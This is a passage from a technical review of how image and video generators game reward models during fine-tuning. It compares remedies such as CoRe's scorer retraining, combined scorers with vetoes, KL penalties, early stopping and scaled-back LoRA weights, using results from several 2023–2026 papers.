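| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

Subject consistency rose as more clips stopped moving. Su and colleagues attribute the failure to generated clips gathering in a region of the scorer's feature space that contained none of its training examples and where it gave uniformly high scores. In a related run, real and generated clips were mostly separate in that space, with only 1.3% of a clip's nearest neighbours coming from the other group.

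The scorer already favored generated clips over real ones before fine-tuning began. At one noise level, it gave the base model's clips an average of 0.666 and real clips 0.551. By step 1,000, this gap had grown from 0.115 to 0.241, so gaming the scorer enlarged an existing error.

The paper's figures for this experiment are inconsistent. A second table also lists a fixed-scorer run at step 500, but with a dynamic degree of 67.06 and an imaging quality of 60.01. In the first table, motion had fallen by that step and imaging quality had barely changed, while the second shows the reverse. An appendix plot of an anchored run also shows no clear rise in the score over 2,500 updates. These may be separate runs, in which case the order and speed of the failure vary considerably between runs.

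A more accurate scorer delayed the loss of motion. Su and colleagues built scorers on the features of four blocks of the generator. The scorer on block 8 predicted preferences best, with 76.4% accuracy, and training with it ran for 850 updates before dynamic degree, a measure of motion, fell below 30. With the other three scorers, dynamic degree fell below 30 after 290 to 510 updates.

### How CoRe retrains the scorer

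Retraining the scorer should lower the reward for a shortcut as the shortcut becomes more common. Suppose 70% of real clips contain movement but only 20% of generated clips do, and a scorer learns to distinguish the two groups using movement alone. Its ideal raw score is $\log(p_{\text{real}}/p_{\text{gen}})$, the log of how much more common that type of clip is among real videos than generated ones. A moving clip scores $\log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25$ and a still one scores $\log(0.3/0.8) = -0.98$, so the generator now earns a higher score by producing movement.

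CoRe, published in September 2026, builds on this idea but does not simply separate real from generated clips. Each round goes as follows:

1. Take a prompt with two real videos, one good ($x^+$) and one poor ($x^-$). Generate a latent $\hat{x}$ for the same prompt, stop at a random noise level, and add the same amount of noise to the real latents.
2. Adjust the scorer's top layers to lower

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,\ell(\hat{x}) - \ell(x^+)}\big) + 0.5\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,\ell(x^-) - \ell(x^+)}\big),$$

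where $\ell$ is the raw score. This loss falls as the good real video's score rises above the other two. Repeat the step ten times with new samples.

3. Freeze those layers and update the generator once to lower $\max\big(0,\ \ell(x^+) - \ell(\hat{x})\big)$ together with two anchor terms.

If the good real video scores 0.5 and the generated one 0.2, the loss in step 3 is 0.3. Once the generated clip reaches 0.5, the loss is zero and the score stops affecting the generator's updates, which happened in 44% of updates with this relative target. Su and colleagues also tried an absolute target of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real and generated clips both scored around 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and the loss kept pushing it toward higher scores.

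The first anchor is the flow-matching loss on real videos. The second pulls the generated clip's features towards those of the good real video for the same prompt.

The poor real videos are meant to keep the scorer from treating "real" as "good". A scorer trained only on real and generated clips can tell them apart by traces of the generator that no viewer would notice, and raising its score then removes those traces without improving the video. To rank a good real video above a frozen or shaky one, the scorer has to learn something about quality. Pairs of good and poor real videos also remain informative when generated clips become hard to tell from real ones. The argument is sensible but untested, because none of the runs Su and colleagues list leaves out the poor videos.

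Some of CoRe's "real" videos may be generated. The pairs come from VideoDPO, which Liu and colleagues list among the projects that took their preference videos from earlier open generators or relied on image scorers.

### Did retraining help?

The table shows selected results on Wan2.1 1.3B. The average covers six VBench scores, including three that are not shown.

| Version | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Average |
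|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 81.38 |
| Fixed scorer, step 500 | 67.06 | 60.01 | 96.92 | 80.60 |
| Retrained, absolute target, step 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 | 83.60 |
| Retrained, absolute target, step 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 | 73.42 |
| CoRe, step 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 | 84.05 |

Retraining with an absolute target raised motion at first and then nearly eliminated it. Switching to preference pairs about motion at step 300 did not prevent the decline either, and dynamic degree had fallen to 47.22 by step 400.

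CoRe's average is 2.67 points above the base model's, but its imaging quality and subject consistency are both about 3.5 points lower. The average of the five scores other than dynamic degree falls from 84.05 to 83.52. Some loss of subject consistency is natural when more clips move, and *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) also reports a small drop alongside better motion scores. But CoRe's consistency also fell among moving clips alone, from 0.95 to 0.90. Su and colleagues attribute this to larger movements, which the generator copies from the real video through the feature anchor. Imaging quality also fell among still clips, from 70.4 to 66.2, a drop they link to the look of the 480p training videos.

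Most of the gain also came before CoRe's own objective took effect. CoRe started from the step-300 generator in the table, which already had an average of 83.60 and more motion than the final version. The appendix lists several runs from this start, and averaging their six scores gives the last column here:

| Objective after the shared start | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
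| Absolute target, step 500 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 79.1 |
| Relative target, step 500 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 80.8 |
| Relative target and feature anchor (weight 0.05), step 600 | 81.9 | 61.2 | 81.0 |
| Relative target and feature anchor (weight 0.03), step 600 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 81.4 |

The last two rows use CoRe's full objective, but neither matches the main result of 84.05, and their averages are no better than the base model's 81.38. According to the paper, the feature anchor adds 12 to 15 points of dynamic degree, which is consistent with these two runs but not with the 86.72 in the main table. It is therefore uncertain whether CoRe improves overall quality.

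The evidence that CoRe slows the loss of motion is stronger. All four versions began with a dynamic degree of about 90, and the relative target and the feature anchor each preserved more of it. But Su and colleagues did not test the same target and anchor with a fixed scorer, so the results don't show that retraining was responsible. The retrained scorer barely distinguished real clips from generated ones, so much of the benefit may come from pushing the generator less and keeping it near real videos.

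On the full benchmarks, CoRe raised the VBench total from 83.96 to 84.92 and VBench-2.0 from 56.3 to 58.03. Su and colleagues report no human comparison. They tested one small model, and the motion measure rests on 72 clips, so each clip changes it by 1.4 points. They give no CoRe results after step 600, although the version with an absolute target reached its lowest point only at step 750. The whole run took about two hours on four data-centre processors, so checking the method at larger scale should take little compute.

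### Discriminators as scorers

Image researchers have tried a simpler version of this idea, in which the scorer is a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated images from chosen reference images. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) fine-tunes a generator with GRPO on such a scorer. It retrains the discriminator when generated images score higher on average than the references, since this may indicate reward hacking. Wu and colleagues also train their face restoration scorer to rate originals above the latest outputs, and *SHIFT* (2026) retrains its scorer against the generator to improve motion in video.

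A perfect, constantly updated discriminator would give the raw score $\log(p_{\text{ref}}/p_{\text{gen}})$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of reference images. The generator's average score would then be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is highest when the generator reproduces the reference distribution exactly. Training therefore favours whatever the references have in common. If the developers chose glossy studio photographs, the generator learns that gloss, whether or not the prompt calls for it.

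The formula also penalises lost variety only mildly. If half of the references are portraits and half are landscapes, a generator that makes perfect portraits and nothing else has a divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69. But if it made a type of image that never occurs among the references, the divergence would be infinite.

Real discriminators make errors, and between updates the generator can exploit those errors as it would any fixed scorer's. Comparing average scores to decide when to retrain can also miss early gaming. Suppose the references average 0.8, while 20% of the generated images use a trick that scores 1.0 and the rest score 0.5. The generated average is only 0.6, so the discriminator is not retrained, even though every generator update makes the trick more common. Retraining on a fixed schedule, as CoRe and Wu and colleagues do, avoids this delay, but the generator can still move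 from one trick to the next if each retraining corrects only the latest one.

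## Does combining several scorers prevent gaming?

Combining scorers prevents gaming only if at least one of them gives the shortcut a low score and the rule for combining them lets that score affect the result. In the most detailed test, by Ban and colleagues, their combination of rewards improved human ratings of two large image generators. But a plain weighted sum of existing scorers made one of those generators worse than its base model, according to two VLM judges.

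### Average, lowest score or veto

Suppose three scorers rate images from 0 to 1. One is a preference model, one checks whether the image matches the prompt, and one checks whether any lettering is legible. An ungamed image shows a plain café. A gamed one has glossier lighting and more detail, but nonsense words cover its menu board.

| Image | Preference | Prompt | Lettering | Average | Lowest | Veto |
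|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gamed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The veto rule used here sets the preference score to 0 if the lettering score is below 0.5, then averages the preference and prompt scores. Averaging without the veto ranks the gamed image higher because its gloss makes up for the nonsense words. The other two rules rank the honest image higher.

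Those two rules fail in different cases. If the preference model scores plain pictures low and gives the honest image only 0.35, the lowest-score rule ranks the gamed image higher, at 0.40. The veto rule still ranks the honest image higher, by 0.575 to 0.45. If instead the nonsense words look slightly more like real ones and score 0.55, the veto no longer applies and the gamed image wins by 0.925 to 0.70, but the lowest-score rule still ranks the honest image higher.

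Taking the lowest score also requires scorers with comparable scales, which preference models lack. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that training on pairs determines only the differences between scores for outputs from the same prompt. Adding 1 to all of a scorer's ratings for a prompt doesn't change which outputs it prefers, but it can change which scorer gives the lowest rating. Suppose one scorer gives two images 0.2 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. The lowest scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the second image wins. After adding 1 to the first scorer's ratings, the lowest scores are 0.5 and 0.3, so the first image wins. Averaging avoids this problem because the constant raises the average of every image for that prompt by the same amount.

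A softer rule subtracts a penalty when the scorers disagree. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong et al. (2024) used the average score minus a multiple of the variance. If two scorers give an image 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.60 and the variance is 0.09, so a weight of 1 gives 0.51. An image that both rate at 0.55 has no penalty and therefore ranks higher. He et al. instead use disagreement to decide which images receive a KL penalty.

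### Errors that all the scorers share

None of these rules can correct an error that every scorer makes. With $K$ scorers, the earlier split of a score into true quality, shared error and specific error becomes $r_k = q + s + e_k$ for scorer $k$, so

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k = q + s + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k e_k, \qquad \min_k r_k = q + s + \min_k e_k.$$

If the specific errors are independent and equally large, averaging divides their variance by $K$. Neither rule reduces the shared error $s$, and a veto doesn't reject an image for a flaw that its detector can't recognise. Suppose the lettering in the gamed café image is legible and scores 0.70, but one guest has three arms and no scorer detects this. The image now wins under all three rules, with scores of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.925.

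Hong and colleagues tested a combination of HPS and an object detector, which still produced distorted objects. One reason is that the detector usually gave clean and flawed images the same score. When the two scores are added, the ranking of such images depends only on HPS, which could not reliably distinguish clean images from flawed ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied shared errors in language models. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a scorer. The resulting 25 scorers were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two scorers from different pretrained networks rated the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time.

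Groups of five scorers worked better than a single scorer, and they worked best when the scorers had different pretraining. Using the group's lowest score as the reward worked less well than using the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. Even the best groups were still gamed when all their scorers had the same bias. For example, summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for summary quality.

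Kim and colleagues' experiment with Stable Diffusion 2.1 suggests how scorers can acquire a shared blind spot. They combined ImageReward and PickScore after putting both on a common scale. For an image $x$ and prompt $c$, each scorer also rated the image against altered prompts $c_j$, such as "three dogs" in place of "two dogs", and the new score was

$$r'(c, x) = \frac{e^{r(c,x)/\tau}}{e^{r(c,x)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{r(c_j,x)/\tau}},$$

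where $\tau$ is a constant. On a set of 27,500 labelled images, they measured how often a scorer ranked an image that matched its prompt above one that didn't. PickScore alone managed 76.4%, the rescaled version 78.0%, and the rescaled pair of scorers 82.2%.

People also found that images matched their prompts better after policy-gradient fine-tuning with the combined reward, but image quality got worse. Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because they had tuned the reward on labels that mainly concerned the match with the prompt. The formula could also explain the drop, because anything that raises the score equally for all the prompts, such as beauty, cancels out of the fraction. After rescaling, neither score rises much with quality that is unrelated to the prompt.

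Combining scorers that measure different things can offset the weaknesses of each. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that a GenEval reward alone led to missing or simplified backgrounds, and that adding HPS produced richer scenes while keeping the requested objects.

### Does a prompt checker stop copied subjects?

*PSR* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; CVPR 2026) applies this idea to the copy-paste shortcut. Its generator places two to four subjects from reference images, such as a dog and a remote control, in a new scene. The generator is a version of FLUX.1 Kontext that was trained on 350,000 synthetic examples and then fine-tuned with GRPO.

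The main reward measures whether each subject looks like its reference:

1. An object detector cuts each subject out of the generated image and out of its reference image.
2. DINO, a general image-recognition network, turns each cut-out into a feature vector.
3. The reward $R_{\text{subject}}$ is the average similarity over all matching pairs.

An exact copy of every subject would score 1. Wang and colleagues therefore added two rewards. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B rates the match with the prompt ($R_{\text{prompt}}$), and HPSv3 rates how much people would like the image ($R_{\text{pref}}$). The supplement to *PSR* gives the weights:

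$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{subject}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{prompt}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{pref}}.$$

Preference has the lowest weight because its values, even after division by 10, are often larger than the others.

Suppose a prompt asks for a dog in a chef's hat, with scores invented for illustration. A pasted dog without the hat scores 1.0 for the subject, 0.5 for the prompt and 0.8 for preference, for a weighted total of 0.76. A newly drawn dog with the hat scores 0.75, 0.9 and 1.0, and wins with a total of 0.86. But for "The cat and the dog are on the beach", one of the paper's prompts, pasted animals may match the text well. If that raises the pasted version's prompt score to 0.9, its total rises to 0.92 and it wins. It would then lose only if the preference model penalized the pasted look more heavily.

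Wang and colleagues state that the subject reward alone tended to cause copying and that the combination effectively reduced it. Their evidence for this is purely visual. One figure compares example images from the two versions, with no rate of copying and no scores for the version trained on the subject reward alone. The available measurements describe the whole method:

| Version | Subject consistency | Match with prompt | HPSv3 ÷ 10 |
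|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.497 | 0.583 | 0.870 |
| After training on examples | 0.559 | 0.712 | 0.794 |
| After reward fine-tuning | 0.673 | 0.783 | 1.124 |

The benchmark uses the same kinds of scorer as the reward, so none of its three columns is a held-out check, and copying would raise the score in the first. In a user study, five people compared the outputs of four generators in 100 cases and ranked this one first for consistency, prompt match and appeal. The other three were rival systems, so the study doesn't show what the added rewards contributed. The training examples may also have limited copying, because another generator had redrawn each reference subject in a new scene.

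### Several face-recognition networks as the reward

Combining face-recognition networks would not remove the incentive to copy a face. Every network gives a pasted reference photograph its top score, so the photograph also scores highest under all three rules.

No published study appears to have trained a generator on rewards from several face-recognition networks together and reported how often it gamed them. If Shen and colleagues had added CurricularFace to the reward, they could no longer have used it as a separate check on ArcFace. To discourage copying, a scorer of expression or head pose would be more useful than another identity network, because it could give the pasted face a low score.

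### The recipe from Arena and UCLA

Ban and colleagues' recipe, published in October 2026, scores each image in three ways.

The preference score comes from the model trained on about 5 million Arena votes covering more than 100 generators. During its training, Ban and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of the images and added noise, so that the scorer would depend less on such details. They repeated most experiments with PickScore instead.

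The faithfulness score is the share of checklist questions, such as whether a requested moon is present, that the image passes. The questions form a tree, so if the image contains no moon, a question about the moon's colour counts as a failure without being sent to the judge.

The constraint score covers unwanted content. Its 26,000 questions include whether the background is plain when the prompt requires it. This score is necessary because a generator can also game the first checklist by adding content that the prompt rules out. One prompt described toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid toy horse on the table, which makes the toys easier to recognise but contradicts the prompt.

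To combine the three scores, each update goes as follows:

1. **Normalise each score.** Subtract its average over the batch of 1,152 images and divide by its standard deviation, which gives $z_{\text{pref}}$, $z_{\text{faith}}$ and $z_{\text{con}}$. Without this step, a preference score that varies by 2 would swamp a checklist score that varies by 0.1.
2. **Apply the gate.** A language model has sorted the prompts into strict, neutral and open. The constraint score counts only for strict prompts, so $g$ is 1 for these and 0 for the rest.
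3. **Apply the veto.** If a detector finds a known exploit, replace $z_{\text{pref}}$ with $\min(z_{\text{pref}}, 0)$. Otherwise leave it unchanged. Call the result $\bar z_{\text{pref}}$.
4. **Add the scores with equal weights:** $R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{con}}$.
5. **Compare images for the same prompt.** Subtract the group's average $R$, divide by the batch's standard deviation, and use the result as the weight in DiffusionNFT.

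Step 5 divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so it does not magnify tiny differences within a group the way GRPO does.

The gate is needed because an open prompt such as "cat in red moccasins" leaves details for the generator to invent. Without the gate, the constraint score reduced a harmless background to flat white. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not and agreed with the language model on 89.5% of them (Cohen's kappa of about 0.75). They disagreed on 20 of the 120 prompts that the model classified as strict.

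### How the veto works

Ban and colleagues first trained a generator without detectors and studied 205 of its failures. They found two recurring exploits. The generator produced garbled or unrequested text, for example on a napkin, and it made images excessively photorealistic, ignoring requested styles such as storybook illustration.

They then wrote a detector for each. The text detector uses a VLM judge on a single image and applies to every prompt. The photorealism detector applies only to prompts that specify a non-photographic style. It uses a judge to compare the image with the base model's image for the same prompt, because judging which of two images looks more like a photograph is easier than judging how photographic one image should be. The comparison is run in both orders.

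If an image with $z_{\text{pref}} = 1.5$ contains garbled text, the veto reduces its preference score to 0. A dull image with $z_{\text{pref}} = -0.5$ keeps that score whether or not it passes. If passing earned a reward, an almost blank image could receive it.

Passing the detector still affects the reward indirectly. If two images are equally attractive and the detector flags only one, the other gets the higher total, so a generator could learn to draw nonsense that the detector misses. The most it can gain this way is the preference score that the veto would have removed.

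The zero point is another weakness, at least in theory. Zero is the average score of a batch with 48 different prompts, but the votes compare only images for the same prompt, so they do not determine how scores for different prompts relate. If the scorer happens to rate every image for one prompt below the batch average, the veto has no effect for that prompt, and an image with garbled text can still rank first in its group. Subtracting each group's own average before the veto would avoid this.

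### What each part added

Ban and colleagues tested versions of the recipe on FLUX.2-dev with 1,000 prompts. The table shows what percentage of the time each version beat the base model, according to Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. The first figure in each cell is for the Arena scorer and the second for PickScore.

| Version | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 / 46.1 | 41.7 / 51.7 |
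| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 / 57.7 | 55.7 / 53.7 |
| + constraint, no gate | 60.5 / 52.0 | 55.6 / 49.9 |
| + constraint, with gate | 64.2 / 58.1 | 56.1 / 61.1 |
| + detectors as a veto | 63.5 / 57.1 | 56.7 / 58.5 |
| + detectors as an added reward | 52.6 / 41.9 | 47.3 / 41.1 |
| Average of two adapters | 66.0 / 62.6 | 57.2 / 62.3 |

The 95% intervals extend about 2.5 points either way, and each version had only one training run. Ban and colleagues also chose the best of five checkpoints for each version on these same prompts, which favours all of them slightly.

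Faithfulness alone had a win rate of only 36.6% with Gemini as the judge, so neither of the first two scores was enough by itself. The paper's text reports that the gated constraint score added 7.1 and 4.9 points over preference and faithfulness, but its table gives 5.3 and 0.4. On a separate set of 791 prompts, the gain was 0.7 points with the Arena scorer.

The weighted-sum baseline followed the published DiffusionNFT recipe, which adds together PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score and brings in GenEval or text-reading rewards at certain stages. It won 29.0% of comparisons with Gemini as the judge and 39.6% with GPT-5.4. It used different scorers and training prompts from the other versions, so the weighted sum may not be the only reason for these win rates. The paper does not test normalisation separately.

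The veto clearly beat the version that rewarded passing, but it did not improve on using no detectors. Ban and colleagues do not report how often garbled text or excessive photorealism occurred before and after, so we can't tell from the table whether the detectors reduced either. In their analysis, clean lettering accounted for 9% of the wins with detectors and 3% without, which hints that the detectors reduced garbled text.

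More preference data also helped. The version with the gated constraint won 53.7% of comparisons when scorers were trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

The paper's over-optimisation curves cover the two preference-only runs. With the Arena scorer, the win rate never rose above 50.7%, and with PickScore it was below 50% from the first checkpoint. Both generators followed the prompt less well than the base model, and the gap widened with training, but the Arena version's aesthetics stayed as good as the base model's or better. With a single score, better aesthetics can make up for missing content. The paper has no matching curves for the full recipe, so it's unclear whether combining scorers prevents the decline or only delays it.

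### Averaging separately trained adapters

The last row of the table comes from combining generators instead of scorers. Ban and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter with detectors and one without, then averaged the two adapters' changes to the base model's weights. *Rewarded soups* (2023) had earlier averaged the weights of diffusion models fine-tuned on different rewards.

A LoRA adapter stores its change to a layer as a product of two small matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, up to a constant. The intended average is $\frac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$. Averaging the small matrices first gives something else:

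$$\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1 + B_2)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1 + A_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2\big).$$

Stacking the matrices side by side avoids the two mixed terms but doubles the adapter's size. Ban and colleagues stacked them for the Arena scorer and used the simpler average for PickScore.

Averaging two adapters halves what only one of them learned and keeps in full what both learned, so it can weaken a shortcut that appeared in one run but not one common to both. The generator clearly lost to the base model on 204 of the 1,000 prompts without detectors and on 234 with them. Both versions lost on 92 of the same prompts, compared with about 48 expected if the losses were independent, so they have many weaknesses in common.

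As a control, the researchers averaged two checkpoints from the same run. With Gemini as the judge, this average had a win rate of 64.4% with the Arena scorer and 56.1% with PickScore, compared with 66.0% and 62.6% for averaging the two different adapters. The PickScore comparison is cleaner because both averages used the simpler formula. Averaging tends to bring the weights closer to the base model's, and the researchers did not test whether shrinking a single adapter would do as well.

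### Human ratings

Arena turned its users' blind votes into ratings.

| Generator | Base model | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 69 points means winning about 60% of direct comparisons, and a lead of 20 points about 53%. The gain for FLUX.2-dev is clear. The intervals for Ideogram-4 nearly overlap, with the first ending at 1208 and the second starting at 1211. If the margins are independent 95% intervals, Ideogram-4's gain is between about 6 and 33 points.

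These ratings support the recipe as a whole. FLUX.2-dev had already reached 1190.3 without detectors or adapter averaging, and the 12 points gained with them are within the margin of error. The Ideogram-4 version used no detectors but added a reward for correct lettering, because fine-tuning had made the text in this generator's images worse.

The ratings are better evidence than a high score from another scorer, but they are not fully independent of the training. The votes used to train the preference model came from the same site, so the generator may have learned the tastes of that site's users. The paper also does not measure variety.

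### Exploits that nobody has seen yet

A detector catches only exploits that someone has already noticed and described. The two detectors came from failures of one generator after one training run. If the veto stops garbled text from raising the reward, the flaw that raises it most may then be distorted hands or a repeated layout, and neither detector checks for those. Developers would have to inspect the new outputs, write another detector and train again.

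The scorers may also miss the same flaws, because the Arena preference model and the VLM judge used for the checklists and detectors are both built on Qwen3.6-27B. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that shared pretraining makes shared errors more likely. PickScore has a different origin, but the version of the recipe that uses it still relies on the same judge for everything except preference.

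Ban and colleagues wrote no detectors for Ideogram-4 because they saw no clear exploits in its outputs. If they overlooked a flaw, no detector would have vetoed it.

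## What does holding the generator near its original behaviour achieve, and at what cost?

KL penalties, early stopping and scaled-back weights all limit how far fine-tuning can move a generator. They prevent much of the damage from a gamed scorer, but because they restrict all changes, they can also block useful ones, such as learning to draw ten objects when the base model can't. GARDO, a method from December 2025, tries to avoid this problem by penalising only suspicious images. It did so with little loss on text rendering but was less successful on GenEval.

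### What a KL penalty protects

DPOK, a policy-gradient method from 2023, was an early use of the penalty in image generation. The argument for the penalty, as *iADD* (2026) summarises it, is that a generator that stays close to the base model can't exploit the scorer's weaknesses and keeps more variety. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, DPOK kept almost all of the base model's variety, while DDPO, which has no penalty, lost some of it.

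Flow-GRPO repeated the test on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on three rewards, with and without a penalty, and chose the penalty's weight to keep the divergence small and nearly constant. The last four columns of the table come from DrawBench, the general prompt set.

| Training reward | Penalty | Training score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
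|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 |

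With the two rule-based rewards, the penalty preserved nearly all of the image quality and barely lowered the final training score. With PickScore, quality remained good even without the penalty, probably because PickScore overlaps with the measures in the other columns. However, the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty prevented this, but they show it in example images and don't measure variety.

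Later measurements are less favourable. In tests by He and colleagues, a uniform penalty kept variety within 3% of the base model's, but those generators reached only 0.81 on GenEval and 0.86 on text accuracy. Passaro and colleagues tested RAM, a newer fine-tuning method, with a KL penalty and found that it still reached high scores but lost variety. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts still led to reward hacking.

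The form of the penalty helps explain why variety can still shrink. Suppose the base model draws ten styles equally often and the fine-tuned generator keeps only one. The KL divergence is then $\log 10$, about 2.3. With $\beta = 0.04$, the penalty subtracts about 0.09 from the objective, so losing nine styles would still improve the objective if it raised the average score by 0.10.

### What the penalty blocks

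The penalty discourages the generator from producing images that the base model rarely produces. Such images may be rare because they are bad or because the base model lacks the ability to draw them. He et al. tested the second case by training a generator to draw one to nine objects and then asking for ten or eleven. They trained every fine-tuned version for 2,000 updates.

| Version | Training task | 10 objects | 11 objects |
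|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The stronger penalty lowered accuracy both on the training task and with larger numbers of objects. The weaker one slowed learning on the training task but hardly affected accuracy with ten or eleven objects. These results compare accuracy after equal training, so they show how much the penalty delays a skill, not whether it prevents the skill permanently. With longer training, Liu and colleagues' penalised GenEval run matched the unpenalised one.

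With preference rewards, *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that a stronger penalty retained more variety but gave up some of the gain in prompt match and human preference, with a similar pattern for its own method and Flow-GRPO. *iADD* compared a DPOK-style penalty with its own method at equal reward and at equal variety. The penalty made training more robust against reward hacking, but iADD's method did better without it.

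A mild penalty can sometimes reduce reward hacking and improve the final result. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained FLUX.2-klein, a 9-billion-parameter generator, on several rewards together. A penalty with a weight of 0.001 reduced early gaming of the secondary rewards, such as PickScore and HPSv2. It also raised the final score on GenEval2, a prompt-following benchmark, without lowering any individual reward at the end of training. When one reward is much easier to raise than the others, restraining it seems to let the others improve more.

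The right weight is hard to guess. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that SDXL produced high-quality images with a weight of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Testing each value took a separate 32 GPU-hour training run. In IPRO, the video method that scores against a pool of faces, the weight also determined whether faces froze.

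### Stopping early

Early stopping needs no extra term in the objective. The developer saves checkpoints and keeps one from before the images deteriorate. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* recommends early stopping even when training with several rewards, because combining rewards delayed shortcuts but did not eliminate them.

The training score usually keeps rising, so it can't determine when to stop training. *EasyTune* (2026), which studies generated human movement rather than images, recommends stopping soon after the score first levels off and using a validation set to choose the exact point. In its example of over-training, the prompt asks for a person to stand up, lift the right foot and put it down again. The generated figure lifts its foot continuously, closely matching one phrase of the prompt but not the full sequence.

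The test also needs to use the same sampler as the finished generator. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, trained an image generator with 50 sampling steps but intended it to run with 250. They measured FID, for which lower is better, on 50,000 images. With 50 sampling steps, FID was best after 100 training updates, at 7.57. With 250, it kept improving until update 450, reaching 5.77, then rose to 6.04 by update 500. A developer who tested only with the training sampler would have kept the checkpoint from update 100, which scored 7.12 with 250 steps.

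Liu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because the penalised generator reaches the same training score with better images. Their GenEval results support this, since the generators trained with and without the penalty both scored 0.95. However, they do not report image quality when the unpenalised run first reached that score, which would be the fairest comparison.

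Early stopping and a divergence penalty could plausibly have different effects, because early stopping keeps whatever the generator learned first, including easily learned shortcuts, while a penalty favours changes that raise the score a lot for little divergence, even if they take longer to learn. Early stopping would not help with the early gaming in *Flow-DPPO*, because the secondary rewards go wrong before the main score has improved.

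### Scaling back the weights

If the fine-tuning used a LoRA adapter, the developer can also weaken its effect afterwards. With $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ for the adapter's change to the weights, the new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + a\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

Setting $a = 0$ restores the base model and $a = 1$ gives the fully fine-tuned one. Clark and colleagues show that the images change gradually as $a$ increases from 0 to 1, whether the reward is HPSv2 or PickScore. Trying another value of $a$ takes no further training, unlike trying another KL weight.

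*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs* shows that this scaling is itself a kind of penalty, under some assumptions. Let $f$ be the training loss, here the negative reward, and suppose the fine-tuned weights $\theta^*$ minimise it. Near that minimum, $f(\theta) \approx f(\theta^*) + (\theta - \theta^*)^\top H (\theta - \theta^*)$, where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Add a penalty $\alpha\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}})^\top H (\theta - \theta_{\text{base}})$ for leaving the base model's weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

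$$\theta = \frac{\theta^* + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{base}}}{1 + \alpha} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}.$$

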